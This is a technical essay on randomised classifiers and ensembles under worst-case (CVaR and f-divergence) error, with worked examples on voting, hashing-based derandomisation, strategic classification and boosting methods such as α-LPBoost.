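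A developer can also randomise less. Predicting the less likely label on a quarter of noisy inputs gives an average error of 22.5% and a worst-case error of 58.3%. Each percentage point added to the average error lowers the worst-case error by about 3.3 points, until the share of noisy inputs given the less likely label, λ, reaches 1/2.

Under a chi-squared ball, randomising can lower the worst-case error even when the Bayes classifier's is well below 1/2. On the noisy half, switching to the less likely label adds 1.5 errors for each one it corrects. By the exchange test, some mixture is therefore better once the Bayes classifier's worst-case error exceeds 27.3%. At a radius of 0.05, the Bayes classifier has a worst-case error of 32.6%, and predicting the less likely label a quarter of the time on the noisy half lowers it to 31.5%. No threshold vote can match this, since no deterministic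 rule makes fewer errors than the Bayes classifier. The threshold result for CVaR therefore does not extend to chi-squared balls, though the gain here is only about one percentage point.

I would be wary of using this analysis to justify a coin toss on ambiguous inputs, because it assumes an adversary who can select the cases whose labels turned out to be the unlikely ones. If the adversary can reweight only inputs, the 60/40 split remains, and at level 0.3 the Bayes classifier has a worst-case error of 40%, compared with 50% for the coin toss. Randomising against noise makes sense only if the developer expects the labels for similar inputs to change, for example because a disease becomes more common among patients with the same symptoms.

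### A vote that does harm

Voting can also increase the error when the labels are clean. Suppose three classifiers are all right on the same 70% of the data, and each is right on a different third of the remaining 30%. Two of the three are wrong on every example in that 30%, so the majority vote has an error of 30%, while each classifier has an error of 20%. The table assumes that half the labels in that 30% are +1.

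| Rule | Average error | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one classifier | 20% | 100% |
| Random draw | 20% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote | 30% | 100% |
| Predict +1 on at least one vote | 15% | 75% |
| Toss a fair coin if the three disagree | 15% | 50% |

The random draw has a one-in-three chance of being right at every point in the region, so its CVaR is 2/3. The vote is always wrong there and has a CVaR of 1. It also raises the average error from 20% to 30%, so it is worse than its members even on unshifted data. The earlier guarantee for votes does not apply, because the random draw's CVaR exceeds 1/2.

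Changing the threshold helps less than it did before. If one vote is enough for +1, the rule classifies the positive examples in the region correctly but still misclassifies the negative ones. The random draw remains better in the worst case, but tossing a coin only when the classifiers disagree gives a lower average error and a lower CVaR than the random draw does. A rule that always sided with the minority would make no errors, but nobody would choose it without labelled data showing that the majority is wrong in that region.

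This kind of failure is plausible in a small subpopulation where each classifier has learned only part of the pattern. High average accuracy would not reveal it, so a developer who plans to use a vote should check the examples on which the classifiers disagree.

### Averaging predictions under a convex loss

The harm comes from turning the combined votes into a single label. Without that step, averaging is always at least as good as drawing at random under a convex loss. Let $g_t(x)$ be the numerical prediction of member t, such as its probability for the label +1, and let ℓ be a loss that is convex in the prediction. Jensen's inequality gives

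$$\ell\Big(\sum_t \lambda_t g_t(x),\, y\Big) \le \sum_t \lambda_t\, \ell\big(g_t(x), y\big).$$

The left side is the loss of the averaged prediction, and the right side is the expected loss of a random draw. Since the inequality holds on each example, it also holds under every reweighting of the examples, and therefore for the worst case over any f-divergence ball or CVaR budget.

In the earlier example, three members assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45 to the correct label. Their average of 0.6 has a cross-entropy loss of 0.51, while drawing one member at random has an expected loss of 0.57. Under squared error, the losses are 0.16 and 0.205.

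The 0-1 loss behaves differently because it jumps at the decision threshold. Where two of three classifiers are wrong, the average vote for the correct label is 1/3. Its squared error is 4/9, lower than the expected 2/3 for a random draw. But once we round the average to a label, the 0-1 loss is 1, compared with an expected 2/3 for the random draw.

Averaging may also take the learner outside the base class. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto give the example of a class with two lines, y = x and y = −x, whose average is generally neither line. If the base class contains the average of any two of its members' predictions, and the loss is convex, a random draw has no advantage over a single model from the class. Linear models that output scores form such a class. For neural networks, Jensen's inequality applies to averaging the outputs but generally not to averaging the weights,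 because the output is not a linear function of the weights.

### How much data a vote can save

So far, the comparison has concerned errors on known data. Votes can also reduce the number of examples that a learner needs to perform well on the population. Aigner-Horev and colleagues prove this for the realisable case, where some base classifier makes no errors, and for Cressie–Read balls of order k > 1. They define

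$$\Psi = \frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\rho^{1/(k-1)}}{\varepsilon^{k_*}},$$

where ε is the target worst-case error and k\* = k/(k − 1). A learner that Steve Hanneke devised in 2016 for the problem without shifts outputs a majority vote, and it needs at most a constant multiple of

$$\Psi\,\big(d + \log\tfrac1\delta\big)$$

examples, where d is the VC dimension and δ is now the allowed probability of failure. For every d, however, there is a base class on which any learner that must return a member of the class needs at least a constant multiple of

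$$\Psi\,\big(d\,\log(e\Psi) + \log\tfrac1\delta\big).$$

On such a class, no choice among the classifiers with zero training error removes the extra logarithm, because the ordinary ERM classifier already achieves this rate. The majority vote avoids the extra logarithm by producing a classifier outside the class.

For a chi-squared ball of radius 0.5, the factor log(eΨ) is about 5.1 at a target of 10% and 9.5 at a target of 1%. Without a shift, it would be about 5.6 at the 1% target, so protection against reweighting increases the potential saving. The constants are unknown and may differ between the two bounds, so a developer can't use these factors to calculate how many examples a vote would save on a particular problem. On other base classes, a single classifier may do just as well.

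Building a vote from weak classifiers can also require a lot of data. Blanc and colleagues construct problems in which m examples are enough to find a classifier with advantage γ under any smooth reweighting, meaning one that does not concentrate on a few cases. On these problems, any algorithm needs about m/γ² examples, up to logarithmic factors, to reach 99% accuracy on the original distribution. If m examples were enough under every reweighting, smooth or not, a constant multiple of m/γ would be enough to reach that accuracy, although the known method for this is computationally inefficient. For an advantage of 0.05, the two requirements are about 400m and 20m examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

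## When the random choice is made and who can see it

Drawing a classifier at random can lower the worst-case error because the adversary has to choose a reweighting without knowing which classifier will be drawn. The benefit disappears if the adversary learns the outcome first, or if the developer measures the worst case over the predictions people receive instead of the risks they face beforehand.

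### Three definitions of the worst case

The possible definitions give very different results in the ten-example case. As before, f₁ (the ERM classifier) errs on examples 1 and 2, f₂ on examples 3 to 5 and f₃ on examples 6 to 8, and the mixture draws each classifier with probability 1/3. At CVaR level 0.25, f₁ alone has a worst-case error of 80%.

If the draw is hidden, the adversary fixes the weights before the draw. No example has an expected loss above 1/3, so the mixture's worst-case error is 33.3%. If the draw is visible, the adversary sees which classifier was drawn and then picks the weights. The worst-case error is then 80% if f₁ is drawn and 100% if f₂ or f₃ is, for an average of 93.3%.

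A developer could also apply CVaR to the data and the draw together. Ten examples and three classifiers make 30 equally likely pairs, of which eight are errors. The worst quarter is 7.5 pairs, all of them errors, so the mixture's CVaR is 100%.

| Definition | Worst-case error of the mixture | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden draw | $\max_Q \sum_t \lambda_t\,\mathrm{err}_Q(h_t)$ | 33.3% |
| Visible draw | $\sum_t \lambda_t \max_Q \mathrm{err}_Q(h_t)$ | 93.3% |
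| Pooled outcomes | $\min\big(1,\; \sum_t \lambda_t\,p_t/\alpha\big)$ | 100% |

Randomising can help only if the draw is hidden. If the draw is visible, the result is an average of the members' worst-case errors. This average is never below the smallest of those errors, and no classifier in the base class has a smaller worst-case error than the ERM classifier. If outcomes are pooled, each loss is again 0 or 1, so the inflation map applies to the mixture's average error, which is never below the ERM classifier's average error. Both arguments also work for f-divergence balls.

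Pooling describes how errors fall after the random draws are made. If the mixture classifies a million people once each, with a separate draw for each, about 267,000 of them get a wrong prediction. The worst-off quarter then consists entirely of people with wrong predictions, just as it would under a deterministic classifier with the same average error. A developer who cares about how errors fall after the draws therefore gains nothing from the mixture over that classifier. The hidden-draw definition suits a developer who cares about each person's risk beforehand, or who expects shifts unrelated to the draw, such as a new hospital joining a scheme.

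Zhai and colleagues use two of these definitions without distinguishing them. In words, they define a randomised model's CVaR as the "expectation of" the CVaR formula over the model's randomness, which is the visible-draw definition. Their formula for an ensemble averages the losses before the adversary chooses the weights, so it describes a hidden draw. The formula gives the CVaR of 20% that they report for five classifiers with 90% accuracy, whereas the visible-draw definition would give 100%.

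Their proposition comparing classifiers of equal average error holds under all three definitions, because min(1, p/α) is a concave function of p. When the draw is visible, however, the proposition does not support randomising. Suppose a mixture uses either a perfect classifier or one that errs on 20% of examples, with equal probability. At α = 0.1, its expected CVaR is 50%, compared with 100% for a deterministic classifier that errs on 10%, but the perfect classifier alone has a CVaR of zero.

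### When random decisions reduce risk in general

Delage and colleagues studied this question for any decision with an uncertain outcome. A risk measure ρ converts the probability distribution of a loss into a number, where lower is better. If the decision maker knows the distribution of outcomes, either of two conditions makes deterministic decisions optimal.

If the risk measure and the set of available decisions are both convex, averaging the decisions is at least as good as drawing one of them at random. This rarely applies to classifiers, because there is no label halfway between "spam" and "not spam" to output.

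The other condition is that the risk measure is mixture-quasiconcave, and it places no restriction on the available decisions. For any two loss distributions F and G and any probability θ, it requires

$$\rho\big(\theta F + (1-\theta)G\big) \ge \min\{\rho(F), \rho(G)\}.$$

The distribution on the left is the one a decision maker faces after leaving the choice between F and G to chance. Under the condition, a lottery between two options is never less risky than both of them. Delage and colleagues show that the condition is also necessary, since if a measure violates it, randomising reduces risk in some decision problem.

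CVaR satisfies the condition. It can be written as a minimum, over a threshold η, of functions that are linear in the loss distribution, so it is concave in that distribution. The CVaR of a lottery between two options is therefore at least the weighted average of their CVaRs, and so at least the smaller one. It can exceed both. Suppose one option always loses 1, while the other loses 2 with probability 25% and nothing otherwise. At level 0.5, each has a CVaR of 1, but tossing a fair coin between them has a CVaR of 1.25.

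Some popular measures fail the condition. One subtracts the expected return from the expected squared shortfall below that return. In the five-project problem, the best single project has a risk of −0.53 by this measure, but choosing project 1 with probability 81% and project 4 with probability 19% reduces the risk to −0.69. For classification under the 0-1 loss, however, the pooled loss has only two possible values, so its distribution depends only on the average error. Even a measure that fails the condition therefore can't favour a mixture over the ERM classifier, as long as the measure never falls when errors become more frequent.

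Whether randomising can help under CVaR depends on whether the adversary can reweight the random draw. If CVaR is applied to the loss pooled over data and draws, the adversary can make unlucky draws more likely, and randomising provably never helps. The gains in the previous sections are possible because CVaR is used there as a worst-case expected loss over an ambiguity set, which lets the adversary reweight only the data. In their model of unknown distributions, Delage and colleagues give the random device the same probabilities under every distribution in the ambiguity set, so the draw is in effect hidden from the adversary.

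Their main result for unknown distributions almost reverses the earlier one. It covers measures that take the worst value of ρ over the ambiguity set, where ρ must vary continuously with the distribution, never fall as losses grow, and rise by one dollar when a certain loss of one dollar is added. For every such measure, some decision problem has a random strategy that beats every deterministic one. The proof extends the Ellsberg urn to K colours in unknown proportions. A player who names a colour at random loses with probability 1/K whatever the urn contains, which for large K is almost as good as a certain win.

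This theorem proves only that a suitable problem exists, not that randomising helps in a given one. It also relies on a quantity whose distribution can be anything, whereas an f-divergence ball allows only limited reweighting of known data. Deciding whether a mixture can beat the ERM classifier for a particular base class still requires the saddle-point test.

A decision maker can also pool outcomes when the distribution is unknown. Sadana and Delage (2020), in *The value of randomized strategies in distributionally robust risk averse network interdiction*, study someone who blocks links in a network to reduce the flow through it. They minimise the worst-case CVaR of the flow, where the CVaR covers both the unknown capacities and the random choice of links. A mixture of classifiers can still help under this kind of criterion. Suppose the adversary first reweights the ten examples at level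 0.25 without seeing the draw, and the developer then takes the pooled CVaR at level 0.5. The mixture's error goes from 33.3% to 66.7%, and f₁'s goes from 80% to 100%.

### The temptation to draw again

A random strategy can stop looking attractive once the result of the draw is known. In the project example, the manager might draw project 4, which has a risk of 1.13, when project 2 is available at −0.53. Delage and colleagues call this time inconsistency. A classifier's developer has the same problem if a single draw selects f₂ for everybody, because the CVaR at level 0.25 is then 100% and switching to f₁ would lower it to 80%. But a developer who always switches to f₁ has a deterministic classifier, and anyone who expects the switch can plan for it.

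Delage and colleagues suggest making the commitment binding, for example by having a third party carry out the strategy, agreeing to pay a penalty for deviating, or announcing the strategy publicly. They accept that some people will instead reject any criterion that rewards randomising. Software that makes a new draw for each prediction seems less vulnerable, because nobody reviews the draws one by one.

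### Upper bounds on the gain

Before building a mixture, a developer can calculate an upper bound on how much it could improve the worst case. Delage and Saif define the value of randomising as the difference between the worst-case results of the best deterministic decision and the best randomised one. They bound this value with a convex relaxation, which can use any closed convex set that contains the available decisions. A crude set gives a quick estimate, and a smaller one gives a tighter bound.

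For the ten examples at level 0.25, a crude set contains every list of expected losses that averages at least 20%, the ERM classifier's error. The lowest CVaR in this set is 20%, reached when the losses are spread evenly, so randomising can lower the worst-case error of 80% by at most 60 percentage points. None of the three classifiers errs on examples 9 and 10. Restricting the set to lists with zero loss on those examples raises the lowest CVaR to 25% and reduces the bound to 55 points. The smallest convex set containing the three classifiers' losses gives the true gain of 46.7 points.

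The crude bound needs only the ERM classifier's average error p. For CVaR it is

$$\min(1,\; p/\alpha) - p,$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 − α when p = α. At level 0.1, a classifier that errs on 10% of examples could in principle gain 90 points from randomising, while one that errs on 1% could gain at most nine. Delage and Saif suggest weighing the gain against the operational and psychological difficulties of implementing a random strategy.

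Randomising can bring large gains outside classification. Guan and Mišić (2023), in *Randomized Robust Price Optimization*, found that random prices raised worst-case revenue by up to 92% on problems derived from grocery sales data. On held-out data, random pricing earned more than deterministic robust pricing under one demand model and about the same under another.

### One draw for everybody, or one per person

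If the shift doesn't depend on the draw, drawing one classifier for everybody gives the same expected error as drawing one for each person, but the possible outcomes are very different. Suppose 1,000 people all resemble examples 1 and 2. With a single draw, all 1,000 get wrong predictions with probability 1/3, and otherwise nobody does. With separate draws, about 333 people get wrong predictions, with a standard deviation of 15. A single draw is also harder to keep hidden, since people can observe the system and adapt to the classifier it uses.

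Guan and Mišić describe an intermediate arrangement for shops. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for three price lists, a chain could use them in 10, 15 and 25 of its 50 regions, or for 4, 6 and 10 weeks of a 20-week season. A developer could allocate classifiers in the same way, but many shifts are regional or seasonal, and the hidden-draw guarantee doesn't cover shifts that are correlated with the allocation. If a disease spreads in a region that uses f₂, and its patients resemble examples 3 to 5, f₂ misclassifies all of them.

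### Trying again until the classifier errs

Separate draws create a problem when people can submit the same input repeatedly. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) point out in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that a random classifier with 99% accuracy on an input will probably make a mistake within a few hundred attempts. If each attempt errs independently with probability s, at least one of k attempts errs with probability

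$$1-(1-s)^k.$$

If the probability s of an error on an input is 1% and each attempt uses a fresh random draw, the chance of at least one error passes 50% after 69 attempts and 95% after 299. The mixtures that protect best against reweighting can have much higher error probabilities on particular inputs. With s = 1/3, the chance of at least one error is 87% after five attempts.

Choosing a classifier at random for each query matters most when an attacker needs only one success, as when a spammer resends a message until a filter lets it through. With unlimited attempts, the message eventually gets through if any classifier in the mixture accepts it. The mixture then has the combined false acceptances of all its members, while a deterministic filter has only its own. Storing the first answer and reusing it for identical messages stops exact repeats, but not slightly altered messages.

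### Replacing the coin with a hash

*On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan, 2019) proposes a way to get consistent answers without giving up the mixture's average behaviour. Let g(x) be the probability that the mixture gives input x the label 1. The developer divides the inputs into small buckets and randomly picks a hash function that assigns each bucket one of k evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and 1. The classifier predicts 1 if g(x) is at least the threshold for x's bucket, so the same input always gets the same prediction. The thresholds of any two buckets are independent, so deviations from the mixture's average behaviour roughly cancel out over many buckets.

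Wu and colleagues restate the guarantee as two bounds that hold on any fixed data distribution. The expected share of positive predictions differs from the mixture's by at most 1/k. The variance of the actual share is at most the fraction of data in the largest bucket times the mean of g(x)(1 − g(x)), plus a term that vanishes as k grows. With 10,000 equally common buckets, the standard deviation is at most about 0.5 percentage points. A CVaR reweighting at level 0.1 can make one bucket ten times as common, which raises the limit to about 1.6 points. Similar bounds apply to error rates. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the proposal, wrote that hashed classifiers performed close to the original random ones in experiments and better than single-threshold classifiers.

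Hashing keeps the mixture's protection only if the shift does not depend on the hash. CVaR allows every reweighting, including one that picks out the hashed classifier's mistakes. Once the developer has chosen the hash function, the classifier is deterministic, and its average error again determines its worst-case error. If a hash replaces the random draw among the five 90%-accurate classifiers, the average error is around 10% and the CVaR at level 0.1 is close to 100%, compared with 20% for the mixture. One hash can still approximate the mixture on a short list of groups fixed in advance.

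### Similar people, different predictions

Hashing can also separate people who are almost identical. Wu and colleagues measure this with metric fairness, which requires the predictions for two inputs x and x′ to satisfy

$$|g(x) - g(x')| \le a\,d(x,x') + b,$$

where d is a distance chosen for the task and a and b are constants. For a set of deterministic classifiers, the left side becomes the probability that a randomly chosen member treats the two inputs differently. They prove that, for any number of inputs, there is a dataset on which the original classifier is fair but hashing treats every pair differently almost half the time. A classifier that assigned labels by independent coin tosses would do so exactly half the time.

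Suppose two applicants have acceptance probabilities of 50% and 52% and fall into different buckets. Their thresholds are independent, so they get different decisions with probability 50%. If the developer instead draws one random threshold for everybody, the decisions differ only when it falls between 0.50 and 0.52, which happens with probability 2%.

A single threshold preserves metric fairness perfectly and gives the right expected predictions, but its average results can vary widely depending on the threshold drawn. In the ten-example case, suppose every correct label is 1. The mixture predicts 1 with probability 2/3 on the first eight examples and with certainty on the other two. A threshold above 2/3 gets eight examples wrong, an error of 80%, while a lower one gets none wrong. The expected error is 26.7%.

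Wu and colleagues use locality-sensitive hashing to combine the two approaches. This hashing tends to give nearby inputs the same hash value and distant inputs different ones, so similar people usually share a threshold, while variation across the population still averages out. The method raises the constant a by at most 1/2 and b by a small amount. The developer must still choose a distance measure that reflects which people count as similar and has a suitable hashing scheme.

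Critics call random classifiers arbitrary because the same person can get different answers on different days, even if nothing about the case has changed. One reply is that deterministic classifiers are arbitrary too, because two almost identical people near the decision boundary can get opposite answers. A random classifier can give similar people similar chances of each answer, but drawing from only a few classifiers limits how similar those chances can be. Wu and colleagues show that when one of m deterministic classifiers is drawn with equal probability, b cannot be below 1/m if the inputs form a convex set and at least one classifier uses both labels. With five classifiers, some pairs of nearly identical people get different predictions at least about one time in five.

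Lotteries have also long been used as a fair way to decide. Delage and colleagues mention their use in selecting public officials in ancient Athens and citizens' panels in Canada. The comparison seems convincing for scarce places among equally qualified applicants, where somebody has to lose, but less so for a medical diagnosis, where every patient could in principle get the right answer. In the ten-example case, the people behind examples 3 to 8, who bear the mixture's added errors, could reasonably ask why the developer didn't look for a better classifier first.

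### When uncertainty deters gaming

In strategic classification, a learner publishes a classifier, and applicants decide whether a positive prediction is worth altering their features for. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, let the learner publish a probability distribution over classifiers and draw a new one for each prediction. The best such distribution is never worse than the best single classifier, because it can put all its probability on that classifier.

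To see how it can be better, suppose a college has two tests. Qualified applicants pass both without preparation, while unqualified ones must cram separately for each. A place is worth 2 units of effort to an applicant, and cramming for one test takes 1.2. If the college announces which test it will use, unqualified applicants cram for it and get in. If it instead tosses a coin for each applicant after they have prepared, cramming for one test gives a 50% chance of a place, worth 1 unit, and cramming for both takes 2.4. Neither is worthwhile, so no unqualified applicant gets in. But if cramming took only 0.8 units per test, unqualified applicants would cram for both and still get in, so tossing a coin would make no difference.

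Geary and Gouk state two conditions under which randomising strictly reduces errors. The best deterministic classifier must still make errors once people game it, and at least two equally good classifiers must have no best response in common. The proof assumes that people do less damage to a classifier when they don't use the best response to it. This assumption can fail, because a response that takes more effort than necessary may still succeed.

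Both conditions can hold without any gain from randomising. Suppose all applicants start with a score of 0, half of them are qualified, and the college can set a cut-off of 1 or 2. If raising the score is easy, everyone moves exactly to the announced cut-off and gets in, so the best responses to the two cut-offs differ, but half the decisions are wrong under either. Under any lottery between the cut-offs, all applicants still behave identically and have the same chance q of getting in, so the error rate is q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 50%. The college with two tests does gain from a lottery, because it stops unqualified applicants from gaming without harming qualified ones.

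Repeated attempts also weaken this kind of deterrence. If applicants in the two-test example can apply twice at no extra cost, cramming for one test gives a 75% chance of getting in, worth 1.5, and becomes worthwhile again. Hashing the application gives a consistent answer only while the application stays the same. Someone with a 30% chance of acceptance could make trivial changes that move the application into a new bucket each time, and would have an 83% chance of at least one acceptance after five versions. Wu and colleagues argue that metric fairness protects significantly against such manipulation. Under their locality-sensitive method, small changes usually leave the hash value, and so the threshold, unchanged.

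## Training the mixture by boosting, and how it performed in tests

The minimax identity gives the lowest worst-case error that any mixture can reach, and the Hedge algorithm finds good probabilities for a fixed list of classifiers. But a single neural network architecture can compute far too many functions to list. Zhai and colleagues therefore build a list one classifier at a time, training each with more weight on the examples that earlier ones get wrong. This is a form of boosting, which they adapt from LPBoost (Demiriz, Bennett and Shawe-Taylor, 2002).

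### α-LPBoost

Suppose the learner already has t classifiers, and let $\ell_i^s$ be the 0-1 loss of classifier s on example i. The next training weights come from a linear program, which is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

$$\min_{w,\gamma}\; \gamma \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i \ell_i^s \ge 1-\gamma \;\;(s = 1,\dots,t), \quad 0 \le w_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

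The constraints require that no classifier found so far has a weighted accuracy above γ. Minimising γ therefore finds the permitted weights that make the highest of these accuracies as low as possible. The developer trains a new classifier with these weights, adds it to the list and solves the program again with one more constraint. The analysis assumes that each new classifier has a weighted error of at most g.

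Every linear program has a partner with the same optimal value. Zhai and colleagues call the program above the dual. Its partner, the primal, supplies the mixture's probabilities λ:

$$\max_{\lambda,\,a}\; a - \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max\big(a - 1 + L_i,\; 0\big), \qquad L_i = \sum_{s=1}^t \lambda_s \ell_i^s.$$

Here $L_i$ is the mixture's expected loss on example i. Writing a = 1 − η turns the objective into

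$$1 - \Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max(L_i - \eta,\; 0)\Big\}.$$

The expression in braces is the threshold formula for CVaR. Choosing the best a minimises it over η, which gives one minus the mixture's CVaR. Choosing the best λ then gives the mixture with the lowest CVaR. The optimal value of both programs is therefore one minus the lowest CVaR that any mixture of the current classifiers can achieve, which is Proposition 3 of the paper.

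The developer can stop training once the best classifier for the current weights has an error no lower than the mixture's CVaR, because the minimax identity implies that the mixture is then optimal.

In the ten-example case at α = 0.2, no weight may exceed 0.5. In some rounds the programs have several solutions, and the table shows those that treat similar examples equally.

| Round | Training weights | New classifier and its weighted error | Best mixture so far | Its CVaR |
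|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 on every example | f₁, 20% | f₁ alone | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 on each of examples 1–2 | f₂, 0% | f₁ and f₂, half each | 50% |
| 3 | Half on examples 1–2, half on 3–5 | f₃, 0% | All three, a third each | 33.3% |
| 4 | A third each on examples 1–2, 3–5 and 6–8 | None better than 33.3% | Unchanged | 33.3% |

In round 4, each of the three classifiers errs on a third of the weight, which equals the mixture's CVaR, so the algorithm stops with the best possible mixture.

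### Keeping the weights steady

The weights in this example change sharply between rounds. Examples 3 to 8 start with 60% of the weight, have none in round 2, and end with two thirds of it. Only two examples have any weight in round 2, so a flexible learner could return a classifier that gets those two right and almost everything else wrong. The algorithm must stop eventually, because each useful new classifier has an error pattern not yet on the list, and n examples allow at most 2ⁿ patterns. But this bound is too large to be a practical limit on the number of rounds.

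Zhai and colleagues therefore add a penalty for moving away from equal weights. The regularised program minimises

$$\gamma + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i \log(n w_i)$$

under the same constraints, where the sum is the KL divergence from equal weights. A smaller β keeps the weights closer to equal. With β = 2, the second round of the example puts about 0.32 on each of examples 1 and 2 and 0.04 on each of the others. The classifiers f₂ and f₃ then have weighted errors of 13%, so the learner still has a reason to classify the other eight examples correctly.

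(The paper prints the accuracy constraint of the regularised program with its inequality reversed. It should be ≥, as in the first program. With ≤, γ could fall without limit, and the program would have no solution.)

Since no weight can grow by more than a factor of 1/α, the KL divergence is at most log(1/α). The penalty is therefore at most log(1/α)/β, and setting β to 2 log(1/α)/δ makes it at most δ/2. If every new classifier has a weighted error of at most g, the regularised algorithm brings the mixture's CVaR to at most g + δ within O(log(1/α)/δ²) rounds. The number of rounds does not depend on the size of the dataset. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 920, ignoring constants.

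### One set of models for every level

In both versions, the training weights depend on α, so a developer who wants protection at another level must train new networks. α-AdaLPBoost avoids this by removing the cap during training. After t rounds, it sets

$$w_i \propto \exp\Big(\tau \sum_{s=1}^{t} \ell_i^s\Big),$$

where τ is a step size. Each error on an example multiplies its weight by $e^\tau$ before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. The level α enters only at the end, when the developer solves the primal program to find the probabilities. Solving it again for another level takes little time and requires no further training.

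On the ten examples with τ = 1, the first classifier is again f₁. Examples 1 and 2 then have a weight of 0.20 each, and the others have 0.07 each. The learner next returns f₂, with a weighted error of 22%, and then f₃, with 16%. With these three classifiers, the primal program reaches the best possible CVaR at both α = 0.2 and α = 0.8. At α = 0.2, it gives the classifiers equal probabilities, for a CVaR of 33.3%. At α = 0.8, it gives all the probability to f₁, for a CVaR of 25%.

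Theorem 5 bounds the error after T rounds. If each classifier has an error of at most g under the weights it was trained on, and $\tau = \sqrt{8\log(n)/T}$, then

$$\max_i L_i - g \;\le\; \sqrt{\log(n)/(2T)}.$$

Here $L_i$ is the expected loss on example i when all T classifiers have equal probability, so the highest expected loss on any example exceeds g by at most the right side. No reweighting of the examples can produce an error above that highest loss, so the bound holds for CVaR at every level. The primal program's probabilities do at least as well as equal probabilities at the level for which the developer solves it.

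The proof uses the Hedge algorithm with the roles exchanged, so the weights are on examples instead of classifiers and shift towards examples with many errors. Hedge guarantees that the average loss on any single example exceeds the average weighted error over the T rounds by at most $\sqrt{\log(n)/(2T)}$. Since the weighted error never exceeds g, the bound follows.

Removing the cap makes the learner's task harder. Suppose two identical inputs have opposite labels. Uncapped weights can concentrate on this pair until every classifier's weighted error is nearly 1/2 or more. α-LPBoost limits the pair to 2/(αn) of the weight, which is negligible in a large dataset.

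The bound is also loose for the number of models that anyone is likely to train. With 45,000 examples, the added term is 33 percentage points for 50 models and 23 points for 100. Reducing it to five points would take about 2,100 models. Theorem 5 therefore would not explain good results from α-AdaLPBoost with 50 or 100 networks.

### The 2021 tests

Zhai and colleagues tested α-AdaLPBoost on criminal-justice records (COMPAS), photographs of celebrities (CelebA) and small photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They trained 50 or 100 base models and used five random seeds. Their supplement lists the settings, including a step size of 1 for every dataset and level.

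| Dataset | Network | Warm-up, passes through the data | Training steps per base model | Examples per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Three-layer feed-forward | 3 | 500 | 128 |
| CelebA | ResNet18 | 5 | 4,000 | 400 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, WRN-28-1 | 20 | 5,000 | 128 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, WRN-28-10 | 40 | 10,000 | 128 |

Zhai and colleagues state in their abstract that the mixtures had better tail performance than deterministic training methods on these benchmarks. The paper gives the results only as plots, with no table or error bars, so the size of the gains is hard to compare with other work.

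A gain is easiest to achieve when α is below a single network's test error, because that network's CVaR is then already 100%. A mixture with a CVaR below 100% is not necessarily useful. The advantage must disappear as α approaches 1, where CVaR is the average error.

Training for 30 rounds took three to six times as much compute as ERM. If compute grows in proportion to the number of rounds, training 100 models would take 10 to 20 times as much. Prediction takes little compute because the system runs only the network it draws, although it must store all of them. A majority vote would have to run every network for each input.

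The tests did not compare the random draw with a majority vote of the same networks. This seems to me their most important gap, because a vote can have a lower average error and, at some levels, a lower CVaR too. *FAIR-Ensemble* (Ko, D'souza and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of what such a comparison might find. On CIFAR-100, a single ResNet50 had an error of 25.1%, while averaging the outputs of 20 reduced it to 22.1%. Both systems are deterministic, so we can calculate their CVaR from these errors.

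| CVaR level α | Single network | Average of 20 networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 83.7% | 73.5% |
| 0.5 | 50.2% | 44.1% |
| 1 | 25.1% | 22.1% |

At level 0.1, a random draw from the 20 networks would beat the average if all 20 failed together on fewer than 10% of the images. At level 0.5, it would need a CVaR below 44.1% to do so, even though its average error would be about three percentage points higher. A random draw could be better at low levels and worse at high ones, and only a direct test would show at what level this changes.

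Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the 2021 results. *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning* (2022) notes that earlier work on the fairness of choosing a model at random was only theoretical. Its tests covered bagging, boosting, voting and stacking as implemented in Scikit-learn, a software library. More recent experiments with neural networks have mostly combined models by voting or averaging.

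### Outliers

Any method that gives more weight to misclassified examples also gives more weight to mislabelled ones. Four of the five researchers behind α-AdaLPBoost had met this problem in an earlier paper, *DORO*. In its experiments, robust optimisation performed relatively poorly on large, real datasets and was severely unstable, and the paper identified outliers as a direct cause.

The exponential update in α-AdaLPBoost is especially vulnerable to wrong labels. Suppose one of 45,000 training examples is mislabelled, and every network misclassifies that example and no others. With a step size of 1, the example has 57% of the total weight after 11 rounds. α-LPBoost at level 0.1 would cap its weight at 0.02%. The weight stops growing if a network memorises the wrong label, but the developer does not want the network to learn by memorising labels.

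*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes DORO as filtering out the worst-fitting training examples at each update. The robust method then reweights only the remaining examples, so extreme losses no longer dominate training.

Filtering does not escape the original theorem if the final loss is the 0-1 loss. If a deterministic classifier's average error p is above the filtered fraction ε, its remaining error is (p − ε)/(1 − ε), and its CVaR after filtering is

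$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p-\varepsilon}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\alpha}\right).$$

This still never decreases as p grows, so the ERM classifier remains optimal. Filtering can matter more for a mixture. In the earlier variant of the ten-example case, where all three classifiers err on the mislabelled examples 9 and 10, no mixture lowers the CVaR at level 0.2. Removing the worst fifth of the losses removes these two examples and lowers the equal mixture's CVaR from 100% to 33.3%. The CVaR of f₁ alone stays at 100%, because f₁ still errs on two of the eight remaining examples.

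The developer has to guess ε and cannot tell from a high loss whether a label is wrong or the example is unusual. A speaker with a rare accent may have one of the highest losses in a speech dataset, in which case filtering would discard the data of someone robust training was supposed to help.

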